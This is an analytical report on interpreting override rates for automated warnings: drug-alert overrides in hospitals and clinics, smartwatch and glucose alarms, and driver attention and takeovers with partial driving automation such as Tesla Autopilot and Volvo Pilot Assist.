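Three large studies allow a comparison by alert type. The outpatient study had 157,483 alerts, and its reviewers judged 600 of the overrides. The inpatient study covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from the US government's patient safety site, reports nearly 340,000 overrides in that study and notes that the hospital's older, home-grown software may not be typical. The third study followed six intensive care units in Boston in 2016 and 2017, after the hospital had switched to commercial software. Most of the figures below come from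 Poly and colleagues' review, and the rest from the studies themselves. In each cell, the first figure is the override rate and the second is the share of reviewed overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types studied | 53% / 53% | 73% / about 60% | 89% / 82% |
| Allergy | 77% / 92% | 82% / 97% | 84% / 83% |
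| Interaction | 60% / 12% | 68% / 62% | 92% / 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% / 82% | 52% / 98% | – |
| Dose | – | – | 97% / 44% |
| Kidney function | 78% / 12% | – / 2% | 97% / 88% |
| Age | 79% / 39% | – / 26% | 2% / 14% |
| Formulary | 85% / 57% | – / 83% | – |

Overriding an allergy alert was usually right in all three settings. In intensive care, many of these alerts were for paracetamol (acetaminophen), and most of the patients involved had a recorded reaction to a combination pill that also contained another drug, such as oxycodone.

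For kidney alerts, the outpatient and inpatient reviewers rejected nearly every override, while the intensive care reviewers accepted most of them. This difference probably comes more from the alert rules than from the doctors. About half of the kidney overrides in intensive care concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. The older software at the same hospital had no such alerts.

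The age alerts in intensive care show the opposite pattern from most of the table. Doctors heeded about 98% of them, and only 14% of the 21 overrides were appropriate. A hospital with such alerts has little to worry about despite the low appropriateness rate, because doctors override so few of them.

Summaries across studies hide these differences. Poly and colleagues give override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%, with 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The 46.2% is their figure for the inpatient study, but that study reported 73.3%. They also say that 27% to 87.5% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, although their own table includes the outpatient study's 12%. Their range for interaction alerts starts at 0%, which comes from an intensive care study that, judging by its entry in another review, seems to have had only 15 interaction overrides.

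That other review is *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022). It covers 34 studies of interaction alerts, in which override rates ranged from 55% to 98%. The 55% comes from a paper with 24,849 alerts over 36 months at two sites in Massachusetts, the same number of alerts that Slight and colleagues report. That paper lists 13,766 overrides, while Slight and colleagues list 14,966. Part of the variation between studies therefore comes from counting rules, as it does with thermostats. Villa Zapata and colleagues doubt that the override rate is the right measure of quality. They suggest counting the alerts linked to reports of harm, though they admit such data are hard to get.

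### Splitting 100 alerts into four cells

An appropriateness rate of 80% doesn't tell a safety reviewer what share of the needed alerts doctors dismissed. Suppose doctors receive 100 alerts and override 90, and reviewers find that 72 of the 90 overrides (80%) were appropriate. The other 18 overrides dismissed alerts that were needed. If 8 of the 10 alerts that doctors heeded were also needed, then doctors dismissed 18 of the 26 needed alerts, or 69%.

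| | Heeded | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning needed** | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| **Warning not needed** | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Doctors dismissed 18 of the 26 needed warnings, a false override rate of 69%. Most of their overrides were still right, because most of the alerts were useless.

Studies that review only overrides can't fill in the left-hand column. They do set a minimum for the false override rate, though. Let *r* be the override rate and *a* the share of overrides that were appropriate. Wrongly dismissed warnings then make up *r*(1 − *a*) of all alerts. The number of needed warnings that doctors heeded can't exceed the number of alerts they heeded, which is 1 − *r* of the total. So:

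false override rate ≥ *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)]

In the example, the minimum is 18 out of 28, or 64%. For the top row of the earlier table, the formula gives minimums of 34% for outpatients, 52% for inpatients and 59% for intensive care. Intensive care has both the highest share of appropriate overrides and the highest minimum for ignored warnings.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical of the rest, but the intensive care team reviewed only selected kinds of alert, about a tenth of the total. It also counts the alert behind every inappropriate override as a needed warning, though under some criteria the override was inappropriate because a test was missing, not because the doctor prescribed the drug.

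### All four cells in Seoul

Park and colleagues judged both heeded and overridden alerts, so their data fill the whole table. They based their categories on McCoy and colleagues' framework.

| | Heeded | Dismissed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant** (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert not relevant** (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors dismissed 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones, which the reviewers thought the doctors should have followed. The doctors could therefore tell the two apart to some degree (*d′* of about 1.7). The 54% figure is based on only 28 alerts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 71%. The reviewers also often disagreed about which responses were right.

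In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists checked 647 alerts at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, mostly ones that the software classed as severe. The medical content was correct in 535 of them (83%), but only 105 (16%) mattered for the patient. For example, one alert correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs for the heart and blood pressure, can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but it fired for patients whose potassium was normal. The hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 kinds of check before the study.

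The same pharmacists also looked for problems without the software's help. They made 244 interventions on ward rounds. For 158 of these (65%), the software had given no useful alert about the problem, so a review of overrides could not have found it.

### Harm after an override

The intensive care study followed patients after the override. Nurses gave the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 reviewed overrides, and a possible or definite injury followed in 56 cases. The injury rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who looked for injuries didn't know how their colleagues had rated the overrides, which makes the comparison more credible.

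Still, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug. The most common was a long QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The team counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an injury, even without symptoms. It also considered the patient's earlier QT reading when judging whether the override was appropriate. Patients already close to the limit were presumably more likely to have their override rated inappropriate and to cross the limit afterwards, so some of the sixfold difference may come from the method. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite another study with a much smaller gap, 9.4% against 4.3%.

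Appropriate overrides were also far more numerous, so the two rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the injuries followed them. The reviewers called an override appropriate if it was reasonable given what the doctor could know, and sick patients sometimes come to harm after reasonable decisions.

Alerts can do good even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found better prescribing in 58 of them. Only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies had weak designs. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that decision support software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it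 prevents injuries. Because researchers mostly measured benefits and harms in separate studies, the agency couldn't estimate the net effect.

### Comparing overrides with the patient's record

Chart review is slow, so some researchers look for a fact in the record that should affect the doctor's decision and check whether it does. For example, if a patient has already taken a drug without trouble, an allergy warning about it is probably false.

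In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before. Doctors overrode 98.9% of those alerts and 98.8% of the rest. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% for milder ones. With more than 100,000 alerts, some of these differences are statistically significant, but they are far too small to suggest that doctors were weighing each case. Masud and colleagues think habit may be part of the explanation. Physicians told them informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

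The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts. The 52% is more defensible because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The 70% also includes patients who received it only before then, some of whom may have had the allergy recorded because they reacted to that dose. Even for the 52%, the researchers assumed that patients who received the drug tolerated it, and didn't check whether a reaction followed.

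*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a very different pattern for a narrower alert, which warns doctors about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a painkiller, and 4% (37 of 949) when it didn't. The rate was also lower for patients with the slowest breakdown (30%) than for those with a moderate reduction (39%). The doctors were evidently responding to differences between patients, but it is less certain that they were right, because one course of painkillers without a problem doesn't make the next one safe.

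Some overrides only postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, their reason was that they planned to measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient first. All three are sensible responses to a single high reading, but Slight and colleagues' finding on promised tests is a reason to check whether the doctors followed through.

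### Irregular-pulse notifications from watches

A smartwatch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, and can warn its wearer about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Like the prescriber, the wearer decides whether to act on the warning. But no doctor has written down a reason or ordered a test, so researchers have to arrange the follow-up themselves.

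The largest attempt was the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 people without a known history of the condition. *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research* reports that wearers with repeated irregular pulses within 48 hours received a notification to contact a study doctor by video. They then received by post an adhesive patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week.

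According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 2,161 people (0.52%) received a notification over a median of 117 days, and 450 of them, about a fifth, returned a patch with usable data. The rest can't all be counted as having dismissed the warning, because some may have gone to their own doctor and others may have started the process and dropped out. The study was designed to test the algorithm, and these figures don't separate neglect from other reasons for leaving.

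Sources give two very different figures for how many of the notifications were correct. The patch found atrial fibrillation in 34% of the people who returned it, and it confirmed 84% of the notifications at the moment the watch sent them. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* treats the 84% as the accuracy of notifications in general, but it covers only those sent while the person was wearing a patch. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* gives a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 92%, which implies a sample of only about 80. The 84% may also be too high for a first notification, because people who received another one in the week of the patch probably had more frequent episodes than the rest.

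The 34%, however, is probably too low. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, a joint statement by heart-rhythm societies, notes that atrial fibrillation often comes and goes. Someone could have had a real episode when the watch sent its notification and none during the week they wore the patch. The true share for a first notification may lie between the two figures. Either is far higher than the 7% of alerts that were relevant in Seoul, and someone who ignores such a notification takes a larger risk than a doctor who dismisses a typical drug alert.

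*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure*, a later study in Michigan, asked people directly how they reacted. The researchers told 2,615 participants, who had a watch and a home blood-pressure monitor, to contact them if either device reported an irregular heartbeat. Ninety-seven did. After excluding people who were under 22 or had relevant earlier diagnoses or treatment, the researchers followed 86, of whom five (6%) turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 they could interview, 26 reported mild anxiety about the notification and six reported moderate anxiety.

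That 6% is not a fair test of watches, because at least 71 of the 86 people had received the warning only from the blood-pressure monitor, and just four were sure that the watch had warned them. The researchers also looked for diagnoses in health records, which would miss anyone whose doctor never found the condition. The study can't provide an override rate because it began with people who made contact, which left out anyone who saw a warning and ignored it.

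### Glucose alarms and insulin pumps

Diabetes devices combine warnings with automatic action. A continuous glucose monitor uses a sensor under the skin to measure glucose every few minutes, and sounds an alarm when the level is too low or too high, or soon will be. An automated insulin pump uses those readings to adjust insulin delivery. An override rate that combined silenced alarms with exits from the pump's automatic mode would be meaningless, because silencing an alarm dismisses a warning, while leaving automatic mode overrules a machine.

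The glucose monitor keeps recording after the alarm, but its readings can't always show whether someone was right to silence it. If the level keeps falling after a low-glucose alarm, the warning was needed. But if the level rises, the alarm may have been false, or the person may have silenced it and drunk some juice. Silencing the alarm is a normal part of responding to it, so a reviewer needs a record of food and insulin as well as the button press. The readings can also be wrong. Lying on the sensor during sleep can make it report a low that isn't there, and only a separate blood test would show whether a low reading was real.

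Once someone switches off a glucose alarm, there are no further overrides to count, just as when a household puts an indefinite hold on its thermostat. The evaluator should report the hours the alarm was off and how many times glucose crossed the threshold in those hours.

With a pump, the evaluator first has to separate the times the user turned off automatic mode from the times the pump exited it automatically. A pump may exit because it has lost the sensor signal or requires the user to check something. Counting these failures of the automation as overrides would make users look more distrustful than they are. The evaluator also has to keep people who give up automatic mode for good in the denominator. Otherwise, the average time in automatic mode will rise as dissatisfied users drop out.

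Judging whether a user was right to override the algorithm is harder. Comparing glucose before and after is unreliable, because people tend to take over when their levels are unusually bad, and such levels often improve anyway. The manufacturer could run the algorithm on the stored readings to see what dose it would have given at the moment of the override, but that wouldn't show much about the following hours, since every later reading depends on the insulin the user chose.

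### What a 90% override rate can mean

In the Seoul sample, 354 of the 382 alerts were irrelevant. A doctor who made no mistakes would have overridden those and heeded the other 28, for an override rate of 92.7%. The real doctors' rate was 92.9%. When alerts are this poor, good judgement would produce an override rate above 90%, and a lower rate would mean doctors were changing sound prescriptions for no reason. By the same calculation, a perfect doctor would have overridden 84% of the alerts that the Erlangen pharmacists checked.

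Some alerts leave users no sensible choice but to override them. In the Boston intensive care units, doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about giving both, because the software still listed the old drug as active. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment after they had completed one. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns managers against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

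But the Seoul doctors overrode alerts at almost exactly the rate that correct decisions would have produced, while dismissing 15 of the 28 warnings they should have heeded. They accepted roughly as many alerts that they should have overridden, which hid the errors in the overall rate. A high override rate is more worrying when it barely changes with the severity of the danger, as in Alabama, or when doctors promise tests and don't order them. It is also harder to excuse when someone has already removed most of the bad alerts. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had spent years doing that, and their heaviest overriders still dismissed warnings inappropriately in about a third of the reviewed cases. Habits learned from useless alerts may explain some of this, but they don't make it any safer for patients.

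To find out which situation it is in, a hospital has to review a random sample of each type of alert, including both heeded and dismissed ones. Each sample needs to be large enough to include a reasonable number of relevant alerts. If 7% are relevant, as in Seoul, finding 50 relevant alerts means reviewing about 700.

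## Checking attention between interventions: driver assistance

Driver assistance is harder to check than drug alerts, where a pharmacist can review both the alerts a doctor heeded and the ones the doctor dismissed. The long stretches when the car steers and the driver does nothing matter most, but the log of takeovers is the same whether the driver is watching the road or reading a message.

Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla sells the combination as Autopilot and Volvo as Pilot Assist. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) summarises the driver's duties under the industry standard. The driver does every part of the driving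 that the system doesn't, supervises the system throughout, steps in whenever safety requires it, and decides when to switch the system on and off. The standard defines a formal request to intervene only for higher levels of automation, so a driver at this level can't count on a warning before the system makes a mistake.

### What cars and cameras record

Takeovers are easy to log because steering, braking and the off switch all pass through the car's electronics. On Autopilot, drivers can also easily take over by accident. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which covers two drivers on 98 trips, found that even small turns of the wheel or changes of speed switched the system off. Other makers' systems allow more steering before they switch off, so the same small turn might not be logged as a takeover.

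The word "disengagement" has two nearly opposite meanings in this research, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Many researchers use it for a takeover, as in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). Others use it for a driver's loss of attention.

No car can measure attention directly, so manufacturers and researchers rely on several substitutes:

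| Signal | Source of the record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Steering, brake and switch data | A hazard the driver never noticed |
| Hands on the wheel | Force or touch sensor, or a camera | A driver who holds the wheel but looks elsewhere |
| Glance | Camera facing the driver | A driver who sees the hazard but expects the car to handle it |
| Attention warning | The car's log of each warning | A lapse that ends before the warning starts |

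Researchers usually add their own cameras and pay people to label the video. They often count glances away from the road that last more than two seconds, the time a car at 65 mph takes to travel about 190 feet. Darkness and sunglasses spoil much of this video, so gaze data tend to come from daytime driving.

### Takeovers per mile

Suppose an update halves the number of errors a driving system makes, and its owner relaxes. In this invented example, each column covers 10,000 miles with the system on.

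| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors the driver caught | 19 | 5 |
| Takeovers for other reasons | 180 | 180 |
| **All takeovers** | **199** | **185** |
| **Errors the driver missed** | **1** | **5** |

Takeovers per mile fell by 7%, which the manufacturer could truthfully present as a sign of better software, but the driver now misses five errors instead of one. Most missed errors do no damage, because the car drifts back into its lane or another driver brakes. These errors lead to no takeover or crash, so nobody learns that they happened.

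The rate also depends on where and when drivers use the system. In the study by Russell and colleagues, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA commissioned from Virginia Tech, the odds of using the automation were about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as on business and industrial roads, and about half as high in rain as in clear weather. A driver who uses the system only on easy roads will have few takeovers, however closely they watch.

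### Safety, comfort and the wrong exit

Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, mostly men recruited through online owners' groups. Some took over because they expected the car to fail or because it had steered towards other traffic. Others were in a hurry, wanted to pass a slow vehicle, saw the car taking the wrong route, or enjoyed driving. Drivers also took over for social reasons, such as a passenger's unease or their own embarrassment at what the car was doing in front of other road users.

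Some drivers take over by accident. Autopilot requires them to show they are present by applying a slight force to the wheel, and too much force turns off the automated steering. "It's very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot," one driver says in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla users.

Interviews can't show how common each reason is, but an MIT dataset gives a rough idea. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 paper, covers 18,928 Autopilot takeovers recorded on video and reports a "tricky situation" in 8,729 of them, or 46%. The rest had no apparent connection with a difficult situation. The 46% is an upper limit for errors caught, since a situation can be tricky without the car making a mistake.

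An evaluator should sort takeovers before counting them, at least into those made for safety, for comfort or out of impatience, for route changes, and accidental ones. Times when the system switched itself off belong in a separate count. Only the safety group is useful for estimating a catch rate. A driver who takes over at a motorway exit knows where they are going, but that is weak evidence that they would have noticed a stopped lorry two miles earlier.

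### A month with 14 new Autopilot drivers

Attention warnings give some evidence of whether drivers are paying attention between takeovers. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial driving automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month after 90 minutes of training. The researchers, from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, recorded 12,161 miles on Autopilot.

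The cars measured the driver's attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added a tone, then two tones. Finally it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They ended 98% of them at the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. Four drivers had all the lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after being locked out, in two cases within two seconds.

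| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The video suggests that drivers had mostly learned the timing of the warnings, although a company that tracked only escalations and lockouts would conclude that they had become much more attentive. In the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did time spent on things other than driving. Drivers put a hand back no faster than before, but they let go again about a second sooner after the warning ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people discovered how long they could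 do something else before the car warned them.

The researchers also argue that the lockouts worked as a deterrent, since they became rarer. That is plausible, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects that person's behavior over a month. The researchers examined only the periods around warnings, so they can't say how attention changed over whole trips.

The warnings were a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands. Drivers could also satisfy the sensor with a knee, which they did in 3% of cases, or by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. None of these actions requires looking at the road. The first-stage warning also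 drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because its message was on the central screen. They spent 77% of the time looking at the road before the warning and 56% during it.

### Does distraction grow with familiarity?

IIHS and MIT also ran a trial with Volvo S90 cars near Boston. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers and found that the longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed those ten drivers again as group A and added two more groups. The table shows the share of motorway driving time in which drivers were handling a phone, the car's controls, food or some other object.

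| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, but the last column gives reason for caution. Group B's later figure comes from only about 36 minutes of driving by the whole group. Nearly all of the distraction in it was eating, grooming and similar tasks, so a few instances of eating while driving could have produced it. Group A's increase was not statistically significant for all tasks combined.

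Group C supplied more than four-fifths of the Pilot Assist hours, and its distraction was about twice the level of manual driving from the beginning and didn't grow. These drivers had newer software, and their introduction to the car emphasized the benefits of the automation, while the training for groups A and B stressed its limits. They also used Pilot Assist so much that they may have grown used to it within days, before the first fortnight was over. The trial provides fairly good evidence that some drivers do more non-driving tasks with the automation on, but much weaker evidence about how quickly the habit develops.

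The press figures also need care. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) carries a correction stating that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later analysis of the same ten people, 17 is the ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks, and the ratio between the end and the beginning is about 10. Both ratios have very wide margins of error, and both describe a rise to 6.2% of roughly one hour, which is less than four minutes with no hands on the wheel.

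Virginia Tech's much larger study found no increase in distraction. Russell and colleagues lent ten cars of five makes to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each, and recorded 70,384 miles with both kinds of automation active. They coded 15-second clips for any activity other than driving. Drivers were doing something else in 60% of clips with both functions on and in 66% with both off, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. The pattern did not change from week to week.

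These results conflict less than they seem to. The Virginia Tech measure counted talking to a passenger and checking the instrument panel as distractions, although checking the panel is part of supervising the car. It also counted a clip with one brief distraction the same as a clip of continuous texting. The Volvo trial measured the share of time that a task occupied the driver's eyes and hands. The closest equivalent in the Virginia Tech data is the share of time that drivers busy with a task looked away from the road. This was 13.2% with both functions on and 11.7% with both off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

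Both studies are stronger for including a comparison with manual driving. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* explains why videos of people asleep in self-steering cars need the same kind of comparison. Viewers can't tell whether the automation caused the danger or prevented a crash without knowing whether the drivers would have dozed off anyway.

The Virginia Tech researchers also examined 449 requests to take the wheel. In 118 of them the driver had no hands on it, and in 83 of those (70%) a hand returned within five seconds. The researchers looked closely at six of the 35 unanswered requests and found that the drivers were watching the road and deliberately testing the system, often while explaining it to a passenger. The study also recorded 71 crashes and near-crashes, with and without automation, and none coincided with a request to intervene. A quick response to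 a message about hands is therefore weak evidence of how a driver would respond to a hazard, which may come without a message.

### The case for functional vigilance

The most optimistic account of Autopilot drivers comes from the 2019 MIT paper by a team under the computer scientist Lex Fridman. Its central idea is *functional vigilance*. According to Edward Niedermeyer's critical article in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the team defined this as the driver's ability to detect critical signals together with an implicit ability to choose when to drive and when to supervise. By that definition, a long glance away on an empty road isn't a failure if the driver is ready when something happens. This standard is reasonable and closer to what matters for safety than a count of glances.

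The data were extensive. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, gives a total of 323,384 miles, of which 34.8%, or about 112,500 miles, were on Autopilot. For each tricky situation, several people watched the video and discussed it until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They judged every driver functionally vigilant in every case. In Rei's breakdown, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and promptly afterwards in 4.5%, with 4.9% classed as "other" and none as late or missed. (Rei counts 8,682 situations, slightly fewer than the paper's abstract.)

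The team's two suggested explanations were that drivers learned the system's limits by using it and that tricky situations came up often enough to stop them from trusting it too much. On the figures above, one came up about every 13 miles. In a comment under Rei's post, one participant described learning that Autopilot handled the crests of hills badly, which accounted for many of that driver's takeovers.

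But the annotators started from takeovers, which limits what a perfect score can show. If a driver missed a hazard and never took over, even late, the episode would not be among the 18,928 clips. The annotators were therefore almost certain to find no missed hazards. Late responses could have appeared in the clips, however, so their absence is evidence in the drivers' favour.

The 90.6% of responses that came early are also hard to interpret, because when a driver takes over before anything has gone wrong, nobody finds out whether the car would have managed. These drivers evidently recognised the kinds of road that gave Autopilot trouble. That is useful supervision, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar failure on a road where the car had always done well.

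Rare failures could also have gone undetected in a study of this size. If drivers missed a hazard once every 100,000 Autopilot miles, a study covering 112,500 miles would have about a one-in-three chance of recording none. At that rate, a million cars each driven 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot would have 100,000 missed hazards annually.

The choice of drivers also raises doubts. The Drive reports that some participants borrowed MIT's cars after background and driving-record checks and more training than a buyer normally gets. Others were Tesla owners recruited through flyers, social networks and forums. Niedermeyer suspects that fans of the company, some of them shareholders, drove carefully for the cameras. He offers no evidence that they did, and he is open about his poor relations with Fridman. Russell and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers got used to cameras in less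 than an hour. The screening and recruitment are stronger reasons for doubt, and the MIT team warned that its tech-savvy sample included no teenagers.

Later MIT research on Autopilot is less encouraging. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed glances around 290 takeovers in non-critical motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most common were glances down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* gives a figure of about 4% for manual driving, but describes it as a share of drivers, not glances.

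A driver can look away often and still be ready each time it counts, so long glances don't refute functional vigilance. None of the later field studies counted missed hazards, so they can't show whether drivers stayed ready. But they do make it unsafe to assume that the 2019 result applies to new drivers or to later cars. The team's second explanation gives another reason for caution, because if frequent trouble kept drivers alert, a smoother system would give them fewer reminders to pay attention. Most of the cars in the 2019 study had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware.

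### Surprise hazards on test tracks

Researchers can find out what drivers miss by staging a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 people supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour in test-track experiments. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing an obstacle. Some drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it with their hands on the wheel, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera and a steering sensor would both have registered these drivers as fully attentive until impact.

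Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 drivers in a modified Infiniti. When a slow vehicle suddenly came into view, several let the cruise control slow the car instead of braking. A takeover log would not distinguish a driver who chose to do this from one who hadn't seen the vehicle. Drivers whose training had led them to expect a more capable system also took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, whether or not their car was more capable.

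*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two modes in a simulator. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later when the car was steering itself, and so had less time left before a collision. The size of the delay may differ on the road, because simulator hazards are more frequent than real ones and carry no risk, but a delay is what the track results would suggest.

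### What crash investigators and regulators look at

Crash investigators see the errors that nobody caught. In 2020 the IIHS researcher Ian Reagan said that every investigation the institute had seen into a fatal crash with partial automation had found driver inattention to be a major factor. In one of the best-known of these crashes, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla hit a turning lorry at high speed with Autopilot on. According to The Drive, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to inadequate driver monitoring and the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would operate. The same article quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users.

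The functional vigilance study and crash investigations have opposite sampling problems. The study starts with takeovers and finds attentive drivers, while the investigations start with fatal crashes and find inattentive ones. Both findings can be correct, but neither gives the share of hazards that drivers catch. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* notes that NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems under a standing order. A crash count alone can't show how many similar hazards drivers handled without trouble.

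Regulators have changed what counts as attention. Under UN Regulation 79, which applied to European cars, a system had to show a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add a sound or vibration 15 seconds later, and switch off 30 seconds after that, according to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*. At 65 mph, a driver could travel more than a mile before the system switched off.

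The newer Regulation 171 requires systems to detect where the driver is looking, with head position as a fallback, and permits hands-off driving while the driver watches the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* notes that many cars approved under the old rule are still in use, so a count of attention warnings from a mixed fleet combines two quite different tests. The gaze rule is better at catching a driver with a phone, but it wouldn't have identified the people on the test track who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

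Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that driver assistance design guidance from NHTSA, the US regulator, was almost a decade out of date. NHTSA was then collecting several years of data on how existing safeguards work, and IIHS had meanwhile started rating them itself.

### Drivers who switch the aids off

Some drivers leave the automation off, which removes the need to supervise it. The Virginia Tech drivers used neither function for about a quarter of their miles above 40 mph. In the Volvo trial, people drove manually more than three-fifths of the time, and all three groups used Pilot Assist for fewer hours in the second two weeks than in the first. Nordhoff and De Winter report that unnecessary sudden braking led some Tesla users to stop using the automation for a while.

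Lane keeping and speed warnings are different because they correct the driver. Lane keeping steers briefly when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, whereas lane centring steers all the time. Once a driver turns off such an aid, dismissed warnings stop appearing in the log, just as with a switched-off glucose alarm. Reagan and colleagues identify keeping these crash-avoidance systems switched on as a current road safety concern.

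How much safety a driver loses by turning off driver assistance depends on the feature. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that lane departure warnings and automatic emergency braking prevent certain kinds of crash, so a driver who turns off lane warnings gives up some protection. IIHS said in 2020 that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a comparable benefit from lane centring, so a driver who never uses it may lose only a convenience.

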